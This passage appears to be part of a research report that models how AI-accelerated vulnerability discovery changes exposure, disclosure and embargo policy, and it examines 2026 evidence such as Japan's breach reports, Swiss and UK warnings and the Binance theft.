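A more direct way to estimate *p* is to count the flaws that more than one person found. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* uses Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004. Of 182 flaws for which Microsoft credited an outside finder, at least 14 (7.7%) had two or more independent finders. This percentage is probably too low, because Microsoft didn't always credit later finders, and there was no way to count people who found a flaw after the fix came out.

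Ablon and Bogart's RAND study of secret zero-days gave lower figures. According to CyberScoop, other people had found 0.87% of a stockpile after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris found that 12.7% of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities had more than one discoverer. The rate ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android.

Herr and Schneier (2017) explain in *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* that their study measured the risk that a second party finds a flaw, while RAND's measured how long an intelligence agency's stockpile stays secret. An agency's stockpile probably contains flaws that are unusually hard to find. Neither study measured *p*, because attackers don't report what they find. If *p* were 12.7%, secret attacks would have to do about seven times as much damage as public ones for disclosure to pass Rescorla's test.

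Rediscovery seems to have become much more common in 2026. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, says its security list used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says that most are correct, and that duplicates, which never happened before, now arrive daily. *Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, tells people who find a bug with AI to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day".

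OpenAI had a similar experience with dnsmasq, a networking program common in home routers. OpenAI's security tool independently found patterns matching four of six flaws that the program's maintainers later fixed.

Nobody has published the share of AI-found flaws that have a second finder, so this evidence doesn't give a new rediscovery rate. It also comes from conditions where we would expect the most overlap, with many researchers running the same few models on the same famous code. Vlcek's observation that different search tools find largely different flaws may still hold for less obvious flaws. But Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare is no longer safe for flaws that any public model can find.

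### How long one flaw leaves people exposed

Suppose a program has one flaw. Attackers would take ten years on average to find it (a rate of 0.1 a year), and defenders would take two and a half (0.4 a year). When defenders find it, they publish a fix immediately, and owners take three months to install it. Attackers can use the flaw as soon as they find it or see the fix.

Defenders find the flaw first 80% of the time, and people are then exposed only for the three months it takes to install the fix. Attackers find it first 20% of the time, and people are then exposed for another two and a half years on average before defenders find it. The expected exposure is:

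0.2 × 2.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 years

If AI makes both sides ten times faster, defenders still find a weakness first 80% of the time, but when attackers find it first, defenders catch up in three months. Expected exposure falls to 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.30 years. So even if AI helps both sides equally, people end up safer, because attackers have less time to use what they find.

The exposure also comes sooner. On average, somebody finds the flaw after two years at the old rates and after about ten weeks at the new rates. Expected exposure in the first year rises from about 41 days to 105. The faster rates produce less total exposure only if the program stays in use for more than about two and a half years. AI could therefore make people safer in the long run but less safe for the first year or two.

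| What changes | Attackers' rate a year | Defenders' rate a year | Expected exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 years |
| Both become ten times faster | 1 | 4 | 0.30 years |
| Only defenders become faster | 0.1 | 4 | 0.26 years |
| Only attackers become faster | 1 | 0.4 | 2.04 years |
| Both become faster, but each fix takes a year to write | 1 | 4 | 0.79 years |

The fourth row explains much of the argument over who gets access to the strongest models. If attackers alone become faster, exposure nearly triples. If defenders alone become faster, exposure is only slightly lower than when both do, because nearly all the remaining exposure comes from the three months owners take to install the fix.

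In the last row, defenders find the flaw quickly but have no time to fix it, and attackers often find it before it is fixed. A delay of about eleven months in fixing the flaw is enough to cancel the whole benefit of faster discovery.

### What defenders found and fixed in 2026

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in early April 2026 to give defenders a head start. Within a month, about 50 partner organizations using Mythos Preview on their own code found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organizations would join. In OpenAI's comparable programme, Patch the Planet, the security company Trail of Bits uses OpenAI's models to search for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse.

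Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. *Project Glasswing* (skybrian, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that 6,202 of the model's 23,019 findings were of high or critical severity. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of 97 fixes. That is about seven reports and fewer than one fix for every 100 findings. The company attributed the delay to a shortage of people to check findings, report them, and write and distribute fixes. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

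Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found it suspicious that almost nothing had been fixed, and criticized the company for withholding the details. Outsiders do need those details to judge how many of the findings are real. But the low number of fixes is unsurprising, because the count came less than two months after the programme began, and Anthropic describes an industry convention that gives software makers 90 days before a flaw becomes public. A count from late 2026 would be a much better test of whether the flaws are being fixed.

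Mozilla did far better with Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found 271 bugs that Mozilla dealt with in Firefox 150, 180 of them high-severity. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. It connected the model to the systems it already had for testing code automatically, removing duplicate reports, checking fixes and including them in the next release.

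Pesoli and colleagues conclude that as discovery gets cheaper, the limit on security becomes remediation, which means fixing flaws and getting the fixes installed. They expect the problem to be worst in open-source projects, where many maintainers are unpaid. To judge a single plausible report, a maintainer may have to work through unfamiliar code, find out which versions have the flaw, and check that the fix won't break something else, and this can take as long for a false report as for a real one.

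Suppose one report in five is real, and a volunteer with ten hours a week needs one hour to judge each report and five to fix each real flaw. With five reports a week, the volunteer can judge them all and fix the one real flaw. With ten, judging takes all ten hours and leaves no time for fixes. More reports can therefore mean fewer repairs, unless the people who send them do some of the work. Security Boulevard's *Torvalds Offers Guidance as AI Bug Reports Clog Up Linux Security Workflow* (2026) reports that the Linux project now wants evidence that others can reproduce the bug and, ideally, a tested fix.

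Better reports don't solve the whole problem. The kernel project had to bring in more maintainers because so many reports were correct. Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large open-source projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026). AI can also write fixes, but Schneier suspects it will get good at this more slowly than at finding flaws, because a fix requires broader testing and a better understanding of the whole program.

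The flaws behind PHP2Shell had gone unfixed for two years. In Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Mihail Kirov describes a publicly funded audit in 2024, in which five people spent 57 days on PHP's core. They reported two problems in the same part of the code as the PHP2Shell flaws. While fixing one of them, a PHP developer saw signs of a deeper flaw, but nobody could build an attack and every proposed fix broke something else, so the team turned to more urgent problems. In 2026, three teams independently found the deeper flaw within six weeks. Tolmo sells AI security tools, including one for remediation, but Kirov's account is candid about what the auditors missed.

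The PHP team's decision was reasonable when discovery was slow. In the example above, at the old rate of 0.1 a year, attackers have an 18% chance of finding a flaw that is left alone for two years. At ten times that rate, the chance is 86%.

### Fixes and rumours as clues

A fix changes the code, and the change can lead an attacker to the flaw. Rescorla thought companies with private source code might avoid this by slipping fixes into routine updates, but he mentioned persistent rumours that attackers were already studying such updates. Unannounced fixes offer even less protection now that a model can turn some Windows fixes into working exploits for about $2,000 each. Once an update comes out, anyone who hasn't installed it is therefore at more risk, even if the company doesn't say what it fixes.

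Attackers may not even need to see the fix to find the flaw. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about, well before the fix was public. Chainguard did the same with PHP, though as a defender. These are only two cases, and we don't hear about the rumours that led nowhere. But finding flaws from hints is a serious problem for embargoes, in which the people preparing a fix agree to keep the flaw secret until the fix is ready. The more projects and companies that have to prepare, the more likely a hint is to get out.

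An embargo is also less useful if attackers can find the flaw on their own. Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, argues that if secrecy delays a fix, maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with AI, since they can't know who else has used the same tool and kept quiet. Another participant in that discussion called public reporting absurd, arguing that it increases the attackers' advantage.

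Which of them is right depends on how fast attackers would find the flaw and how much time publication saves. Suppose maintainers can release a fix in seven days if they work in public, but need 90 days under an embargo. Publication exposes people for all seven days, but the embargo leaves them exposed only if attackers find the flaw during the 90 days.

| Attackers' rate of discovery | Expected exposure before the fix, in public | Expected exposure before the fix, under embargo |
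|---|---|---|
| 0.1 a year | 7 days | 1 day |
| 1 a year | 7 days | 10 days |
| 10 a year | 7 days | 57 days |

An embargo is clearly better than early disclosure at the old rate of discovery and clearly worse when somebody finds the flaw every few weeks. But early disclosure makes sense only when it speeds up the repair. If an overworked volunteer would need 90 days either way, early disclosure exposes people for all 90, and the embargo is better at every rate in the table.

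Disclosing a flaw often speeds up repairs by pressuring the software's maker. Ozment describes research by Arora and colleagues in which immediate disclosure led companies to release fixes sooner but also led to more attacks. In their model, the best policy was a deadline shorter than the company would choose. Another model Ozment describes has no single best deadline, because the right one depends on how hard the fix is, how dangerous the flaw is and who uses the software.

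Linux's maintainers have settled on a compromise in which they discuss most AI-found bugs in public but ask finders not to publish the test that triggers the bug. Serious flaws that attackers could readily exploit still go to a private list, according to Security Boulevard. Tom's Hardware reports that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had called that list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers couldn't see that others had already reported the same bug. Once a fix for a secret flaw is ready, the kernel team will normally hold it back for no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, according to the Linux kernel documentation.

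### Machines that nobody can fix

Rescorla's argument is still strong for equipment that can't receive a fix. Schneier points out that many connected devices run software nobody maintains, and that some of them can't accept updates. Power grids, pipelines and chemical plants also run a lot of old software.

Suppose a factory controller has a flaw that its maker never fixes, and the controller stays in use for ten years. If attackers find the flaw at a rate of 0.1 a year and nobody else looks, the controller is exposed for an average of 3.7 of those years. If AI makes attackers ten times faster at finding it, the average rises to 9.0 years.

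Defenders can make this worse by publishing a fix for a newer product. The old controller, which gets no updates, may have the same flaw, and the fix reveals it. If defenders find the flaw at their old rate of 0.4 a year and publish a fix, the controller is exposed for 8.0 years instead of 3.7, even if attackers have no AI. The fix helps the owners of newer products but harms the factory.

But a warning can still help an owner who acts on it. The factory could disconnect the controller from the internet, put a filter in front of it that blocks known attacks, or replace it. In The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises organizations to start with systems that outsiders can reach, and says some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody can secure it. That is sound advice, but the owners who have neglected security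 longest are often the least able to pay for new equipment.

### Whether defenders eventually win

In Schneier's optimistic view, defenders will use AI to find and fix flaws before software comes out, so new programs will contain few easy-to-find flaws. Defenders could also share what they find and split the cost of searching. Eventually, AI agents might search the software on a network continuously and repair it without waiting for its maker. This would require changes to software licences, since makers now control when customers get security fixes.

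The optimistic view depends on flaws disappearing faster than programmers add new ones. Suppose new code adds ten flaws a year. If attackers can use each flaw for 0.75 years, they have an average of 7.5 available at any time. Cutting the exposure to 0.30 years reduces that average to three. But if companies use AI to write much more code, adding 25 flaws a year, the average returns to 7.5. Schneier said in April 2026 that AI-written code was generally full of vulnerabilities, but he expected it to improve.

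A pessimist could add that an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders missed. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and defenders fix 90. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining ten, the attacker has an 89% chance of finding at least one. Defenders would have to fix 99 of the 100 to reduce that to 20%. The remaining flaws would also be the hardest to find, and Schneier expects them to become more valuable to spies and criminals who can keep them secret. Attackers might also turn to old equipment, to deceiving people, or to manipulating the AI systems that defend a network.

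The pessimistic view seems more likely to be right about old equipment and underfunded projects, and the optimistic one about well-funded products that update themselves, such as browsers. Firefox could also help settle how large the supply of flaws is. Rescorla, Ozment and Schechter couldn't tell whether flaws were running out or people were looking less. Mozilla can now run the same model on the same code with the same budget every few months and see whether it finds fewer flaws each time. Even if it does, a stronger model may find more, as Mythos Preview did after an older model had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox.

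## Measuring whether realized harm has risen

By autumn 2026, several governments were reporting more attacks by people using AI. Most of their reports don't measure harm, and few separate the effect of cheaper discovery from the other ways AI helps attackers.

### What would count as evidence

Realized harm includes lost money, service outages, and harm to people's data or safety. Measuring the effect of cheaper discovery means comparing this harm with what would have occurred without cheaper discovery. Suppose a country's losses from cyberattacks rise from $100 million to $130 million, but would have reached $120 million without cheaper discovery because more businesses moved online. Cheaper discovery then added $10 million, not the full $30 million. It could also add to losses without the total rising, if better backups save as much as the extra attacks cost.

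The comparison also has to hold AI's other effects constant. If AI agents break into companies with stolen passwords, AI has increased harm, but the same harm would have happened even if vulnerabilities were still expensive to find.

Attempted attacks are easy to count but a poor measure of harm. Automated attackers can make far more attempts than a person would, so the count can rise without any more victims, as seems to have happened in the first days of PHP2Shell. Attacks on decoy servers harm nobody, and criminals' lists of victims can grow just because fewer victims pay.

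A good count of realized harm would sort service outages by cause and record those from rushed fixes separately from attacks. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) list recent security trouble that includes a halt to US flights caused by a router upgrade, with no attacker involved. They expect more outages of this kind as organizations rush to install fixes. If a rushed fix for an AI-found flaw caused an outage, that outage would be a harm resulting from cheaper discovery.

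### Japan's 830 reports

Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission publishes the most detailed official figures, in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向*. They cover reports of personal data leaked through unauthorized access.

| 2026 | Reports | Reports a day | Leaks affecting over 1 million people | Number of people unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 | 5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 | 11 |
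| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 | 15 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 | 10 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 | 15 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 | 57 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 | 197 |

The daily rate in October was about five times September's and more than nine times April's. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 1,256 reports for the whole previous fiscal year.

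The number of reports can differ from the number of break-ins, however. Companies must also report suspected leaks, and when a contractor loses a client's data, both may report it. A break-in at one supplier with 50 clients could produce 51 reports. This may matter a lot, since *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a surge in this kind of breach. The commission also dates each report by when it arrived, so a break-in from August can appear in October's total.

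Reporting probably changed during those 16 days. On 9 October Japan's national cyber office urged businesses to check their access logs and the contractors that handle their data (林, 2026, *国家サイバー統括室、不正アクセスによる漏えい事案受け注意喚起 「いつ攻撃受けてもおかしくない」*). Companies that followed this advice would have found some older break-ins. The share of reports in which the number of people affected was unknown also rose, from 3% in April to 24% in October, which suggests that companies were reporting sooner or on weaker suspicion.

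These changes probably don't explain the whole rise. Even if half of October's reports were duplicates and half of the rest concerned older break-ins, about 208 reports would remain over 16 days, or 13 a day, which is still above September's unadjusted rate. Daily reports of leaks affecting more than a million people also rose about eightfold, and companies are less likely to report a leak that large on a vague suspicion. Unless a few suppliers account for most of the reports, break-ins very likely increased, though possibly by much less than fivefold.

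Another count, in Haberler's *Japon şirketlerinde yapay zekayla veri ihlalleri arttı, ekimde 193 vaka bildirildi* (2026), is 193 incidents for all of October, 138% more than in September. Both counts show an increase, but their totals differ widely.

The commission's total of 260 million people affected since April is about twice Japan's population, because it counts many people more than once. It also leaves out leaks reported by financial and telecommunications companies. It doesn't show how many people lost money, or whether the data included anything more sensitive than an email address.

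The evidence about the cause is weaker. *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI tools. According to 日本時事新聞's *攻撃にAI使用の可能性高い 政府が事業者に注意喚起、低リスクの弱点も組み合わせ侵入か* (2026), the cyber office thought attackers were probably using AI to research targets and break in, and might be combining weaknesses that each seemed minor. Finding such combinations would be a form of discovery and exploit-building. But the office was judging what was likely and gave no count of cases.

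### Warnings from Britain, Switzerland and the FBI

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) gives no figure for the rise. Organizations in several sectors had described attacks by agentic frameworks, programs that let AI agents carry out an intrusion.

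AI-assisted attacks can increase while the total number of attacks stays the same. If criminals make 100 attacks a month and the number using AI goes from 10 to 60, AI-assisted attacks have risen sixfold, but there are no more victims than before. The recorded number can also rise because investigators recognize AI agents more easily once they know which tools to look for. The NCSC's account suggests a real change, because it describes attackers working faster and more cheaply, but it doesn't show how much harm this added.

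The NCSC was clearer about the cause, saying that none of the weaknesses were new and that the agents' tools gave attackers no capability they couldn't already get. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) lists the weaknesses, including systems that didn't require a password and login details left in stored code. Some of the attacks took services offline, and others gave the attackers access they could use later.

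This points to automated operations rather than the discovery of new flaws in widely used software. The two overlap slightly, though. An agent that finds a forgotten key in one company's systems has found a vulnerability there, even though forgotten keys are a well-known problem. But the agent has to repeat the search for every victim, so the cost of searching behaves like an operating cost.

Switzerland's figures are the most specific. Its cybersecurity agency confirmed five attacks by AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, and two of those three succeeded but caused no major disruption.

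Victims reported these cases voluntarily, within a few days of one another. An organization that blocked an agent might never notice it or might see no reason to call the government, so four out of five is not the agents' success rate. The absence of earlier confirmed cases also doesn't show that there were no earlier attacks. In its first notice, the agency said that the agents got in every time, and it hasn't explained why the count changed. The agency also said that the number of AI attack tools reachable online had nearly doubled since October, but this doesn't measure attacks, because one tool may be used against hundreds of organizations or none.

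The Swiss agency said attackers often use such agents to scan for known weaknesses that owners haven't fixed, which again looks more like automating attacks than discovering new weaknesses. Italian officials described agents breaking into many systems within hours but didn't say whether the break-ins caused losses. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed hackers were using ARTEX, the attack framework that spread after its developer removed it, but the warning doesn't establish how many people the tool has harmed.

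### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. This was nearly eight times the known ransom payments worldwide in 2025 and about 22 times the $290 million stolen from Drift, another cryptocurrency platform, earlier in 2026.

The size of the loss from the Binance theft depends on what we count. On the day of the theft, White estimated that up to $5.5 billion had been stolen and that the attacker still controlled between $1.5 billion and $3 billion (*Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, 2026). One tracking firm reported a higher total, but it included frozen tokens and valued others at prices the attacker could never get by selling them. Another firm traced $6.36 billion in transfers (EconoTimes, *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft*, 2026).

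Binance later said that it and other companies had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, leaving about $3.5 billion out of reach. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October and promised to cover every customer's loss. If it keeps that promise, most of the loss will fall on the company, and counting the people harmed would give a very different impression of the theft than counting the dollars lost.

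The theft doesn't seem to have depended on a new vulnerability. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that began in June, when an engineer downloaded a fake installer for a popular AI coding tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September they persuaded another engineer to download an infected file as part of a fake job interview. They eventually reached the systems that control the company's wallets and used stolen credentials to start the transfers.

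Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, reports that the attackers used one of Binance's own internal AI tools to take over two more developers' computers. This differs from using AI to find flaws. The FBI blamed the North Korean group TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Security experts believe that North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people, according to Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*. Their belief is plausible, but it concerns the hackers' general methods and doesn't show that AI made this theft possible. Binance has hired a security company to check its findings, so the account could still change.

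If we compared total losses in 2025 and 2026, this one theft could make cheaper discovery look disastrous, even though cheaper discovery probably had little to do with the theft. Leaving the theft out would also be a mistake, because rare, enormous losses may be a large part of the danger.

Suppose thefts this large used to happen once in ten years on average, and AI has doubled the rate to once in five. The chance of at least one in a given year rises from about 10% to 18%. Someone who began 2026 thinking the rate was equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same should now put the chance that it doubled at about 66%. After a year without such a theft, the figure would have been about 48%. One year of data therefore moves the estimate only a little, whether or not a theft happens. Reporting the total with and without the largest event helps, as does reporting the number of thefts above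 a fixed size, because a single case can't dominate that count.

### From test scores to expected losses

Because harm is so hard to observe, some researchers estimate it from what AI models can do in tests. Murray and colleagues give a full worked example for extortion groups that attack small companies. Without AI, the expected annual loss is:

10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success = about $102 million

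The loss per success combines $650,000 for recovery with an average ransom of $165,000, on the assumption that 30% of victims pay.

The researchers then estimated how AI changes these inputs, using two sets of test problems. Cybench contains 40 problems from hacking contests, and BountyBench contains 40 real vulnerabilities from bug-bounty programmes. They asked experts how many groups of attackers there would be, and how often they would succeed, if attackers had a model that could solve a given problem. Nine of the 43 experts they invited agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 best guesses for this scenario, along with the highest and lowest plausible values. The experts then discussed their answers and gave a second set. Finally, a computer repeatedly drew random values from each expert's ranges and multiplied them together to get a range of expected losses.

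The step from test scores to attackers' results has the least evidence. Murray and colleagues concede that they have no verifiable data linking the two. They used Cybench to estimate changes in the ransom because Cybench includes cryptography problems, but they acknowledge that ransom size may have little to do with either test. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

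The resulting uncertainty is large. For the AI of late 2025, estimates from a language model simulating the experts range from about 4 to 58 groups, excluding the highest and lowest 5%. With the other inputs at their baseline values, this range implies an annual loss of between $38 million and $592 million.

The researchers could check part of their baseline. Their figures imply a believable income of about $210,000 a year for each group member before costs, and ransom payments consistent with the known worldwide total. They had no similar check on the effect of AI. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) defends expert judgement by noting that the US nuclear regulator also uses it. But nuclear engineers can compare many of their estimates with records of how often pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable records for AI-assisted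 attacks.

The PaperCut campaign casts doubt on the simulated experts' view that attempts per attacker would never be the largest source of change, because it suggests that attackers can greatly increase their attempts. The baseline assumes that each group makes 200 attacks a year, while the PaperCut attacker broke into 395 organizations in about two days. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since most of those break-ins fell far short of a completed extortion attack.

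The model also leaves out improvements in defence and assumes that attackers have full access to the AI. Its main use is to show which inputs matter and where people disagree. It can't establish that harm has risen, because its estimate of AI's effect comes from experts' expectations rather than observed losses.

### Studies that could separate the causes

A better approach would copy the studies of car theft. Researchers could count the victims of attacks on software that defenders have searched with AI, and compare that with the count for similar software they haven't searched this way.

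Defenders search the most important software first, and attackers prefer it too, which makes the effect of searching hard to isolate. If a defensive programme had 200 suitable projects and could search only 100 in the first six months, it could choose those 100 at random and search the rest afterwards. Any large difference in attacks between the two groups during those six months would then probably come from the search. Attackers might move from the searched projects to the others, so researchers would also need to track the total number of attacks.

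Such a study would have to be large. Suppose attackers exploit 2% of projects in a year, and the search halves this to 1%. With 100 projects in each group, we would expect two exploited projects without the search and one with it, a difference that could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the study would need about 2,300 projects in each group. It would also measure only what happens when defenders search, because assigning software to criminals would be unethical.

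To study attackers, researchers could compare attacks before and after the release of a capable model that anyone can download. They could use attacks that don't depend on vulnerabilities to estimate what would have happened without the release. Suppose monthly break-ins through vulnerabilities rise from 100 to 180 after a release, while break-ins through stolen passwords rise from 200 to 240. If both would have grown by 20% without the release, there would have been 120 break-ins through vulnerabilities, so the release accounts for about 60 extra break-ins a month rather than 80.

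This comparison would probably underestimate AI's total effect, because the same model can also help criminals steal and use passwords. It would also miss attackers who take months to adopt the model, and new models now come out so often that their effects overlap. A more precise version would compare attacks on flaws that the new model can exploit in tests with attacks on similar flaws that it can't. If attacks rose mainly on the first group, and soon after the release, a general rise in crime would not easily explain the increase. Researchers would have to choose the two groups before looking at the attack data, so that the data couldn't influence their choice.

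Even a well-designed comparison needs a consistent count of victims. Insurers could provide one by publishing cyber claims per thousand policies, as car insurers do for thefts. Policyholders have a reason to report a loss, and insurers know how many organizations had no claim. But insured companies tend to have better security than uninsured ones, so the figures would miss many of the weakest targets. Governments could fill that gap by inspecting a random sample of organizations every few months, whether or not they had reported anything. If inspectors checked the same way each time, a public warning like Japan's couldn't create an apparent surge.

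Investigators also need to record which part of an attack AI made easier. For each break-in, they could note whether the attacker used a known or a new vulnerability, whether a working exploit was already public, and how much of the intrusion AI agents carried out. If harm rose mainly in attacks that used known vulnerabilities and public exploits, the likely cause would be that attacks had become easier to carry out. A rise in attacks that used previously unknown vulnerabilities would be much stronger evidence for cheaper discovery, especially if the attackers had never been able to obtain such vulnerabilities before.
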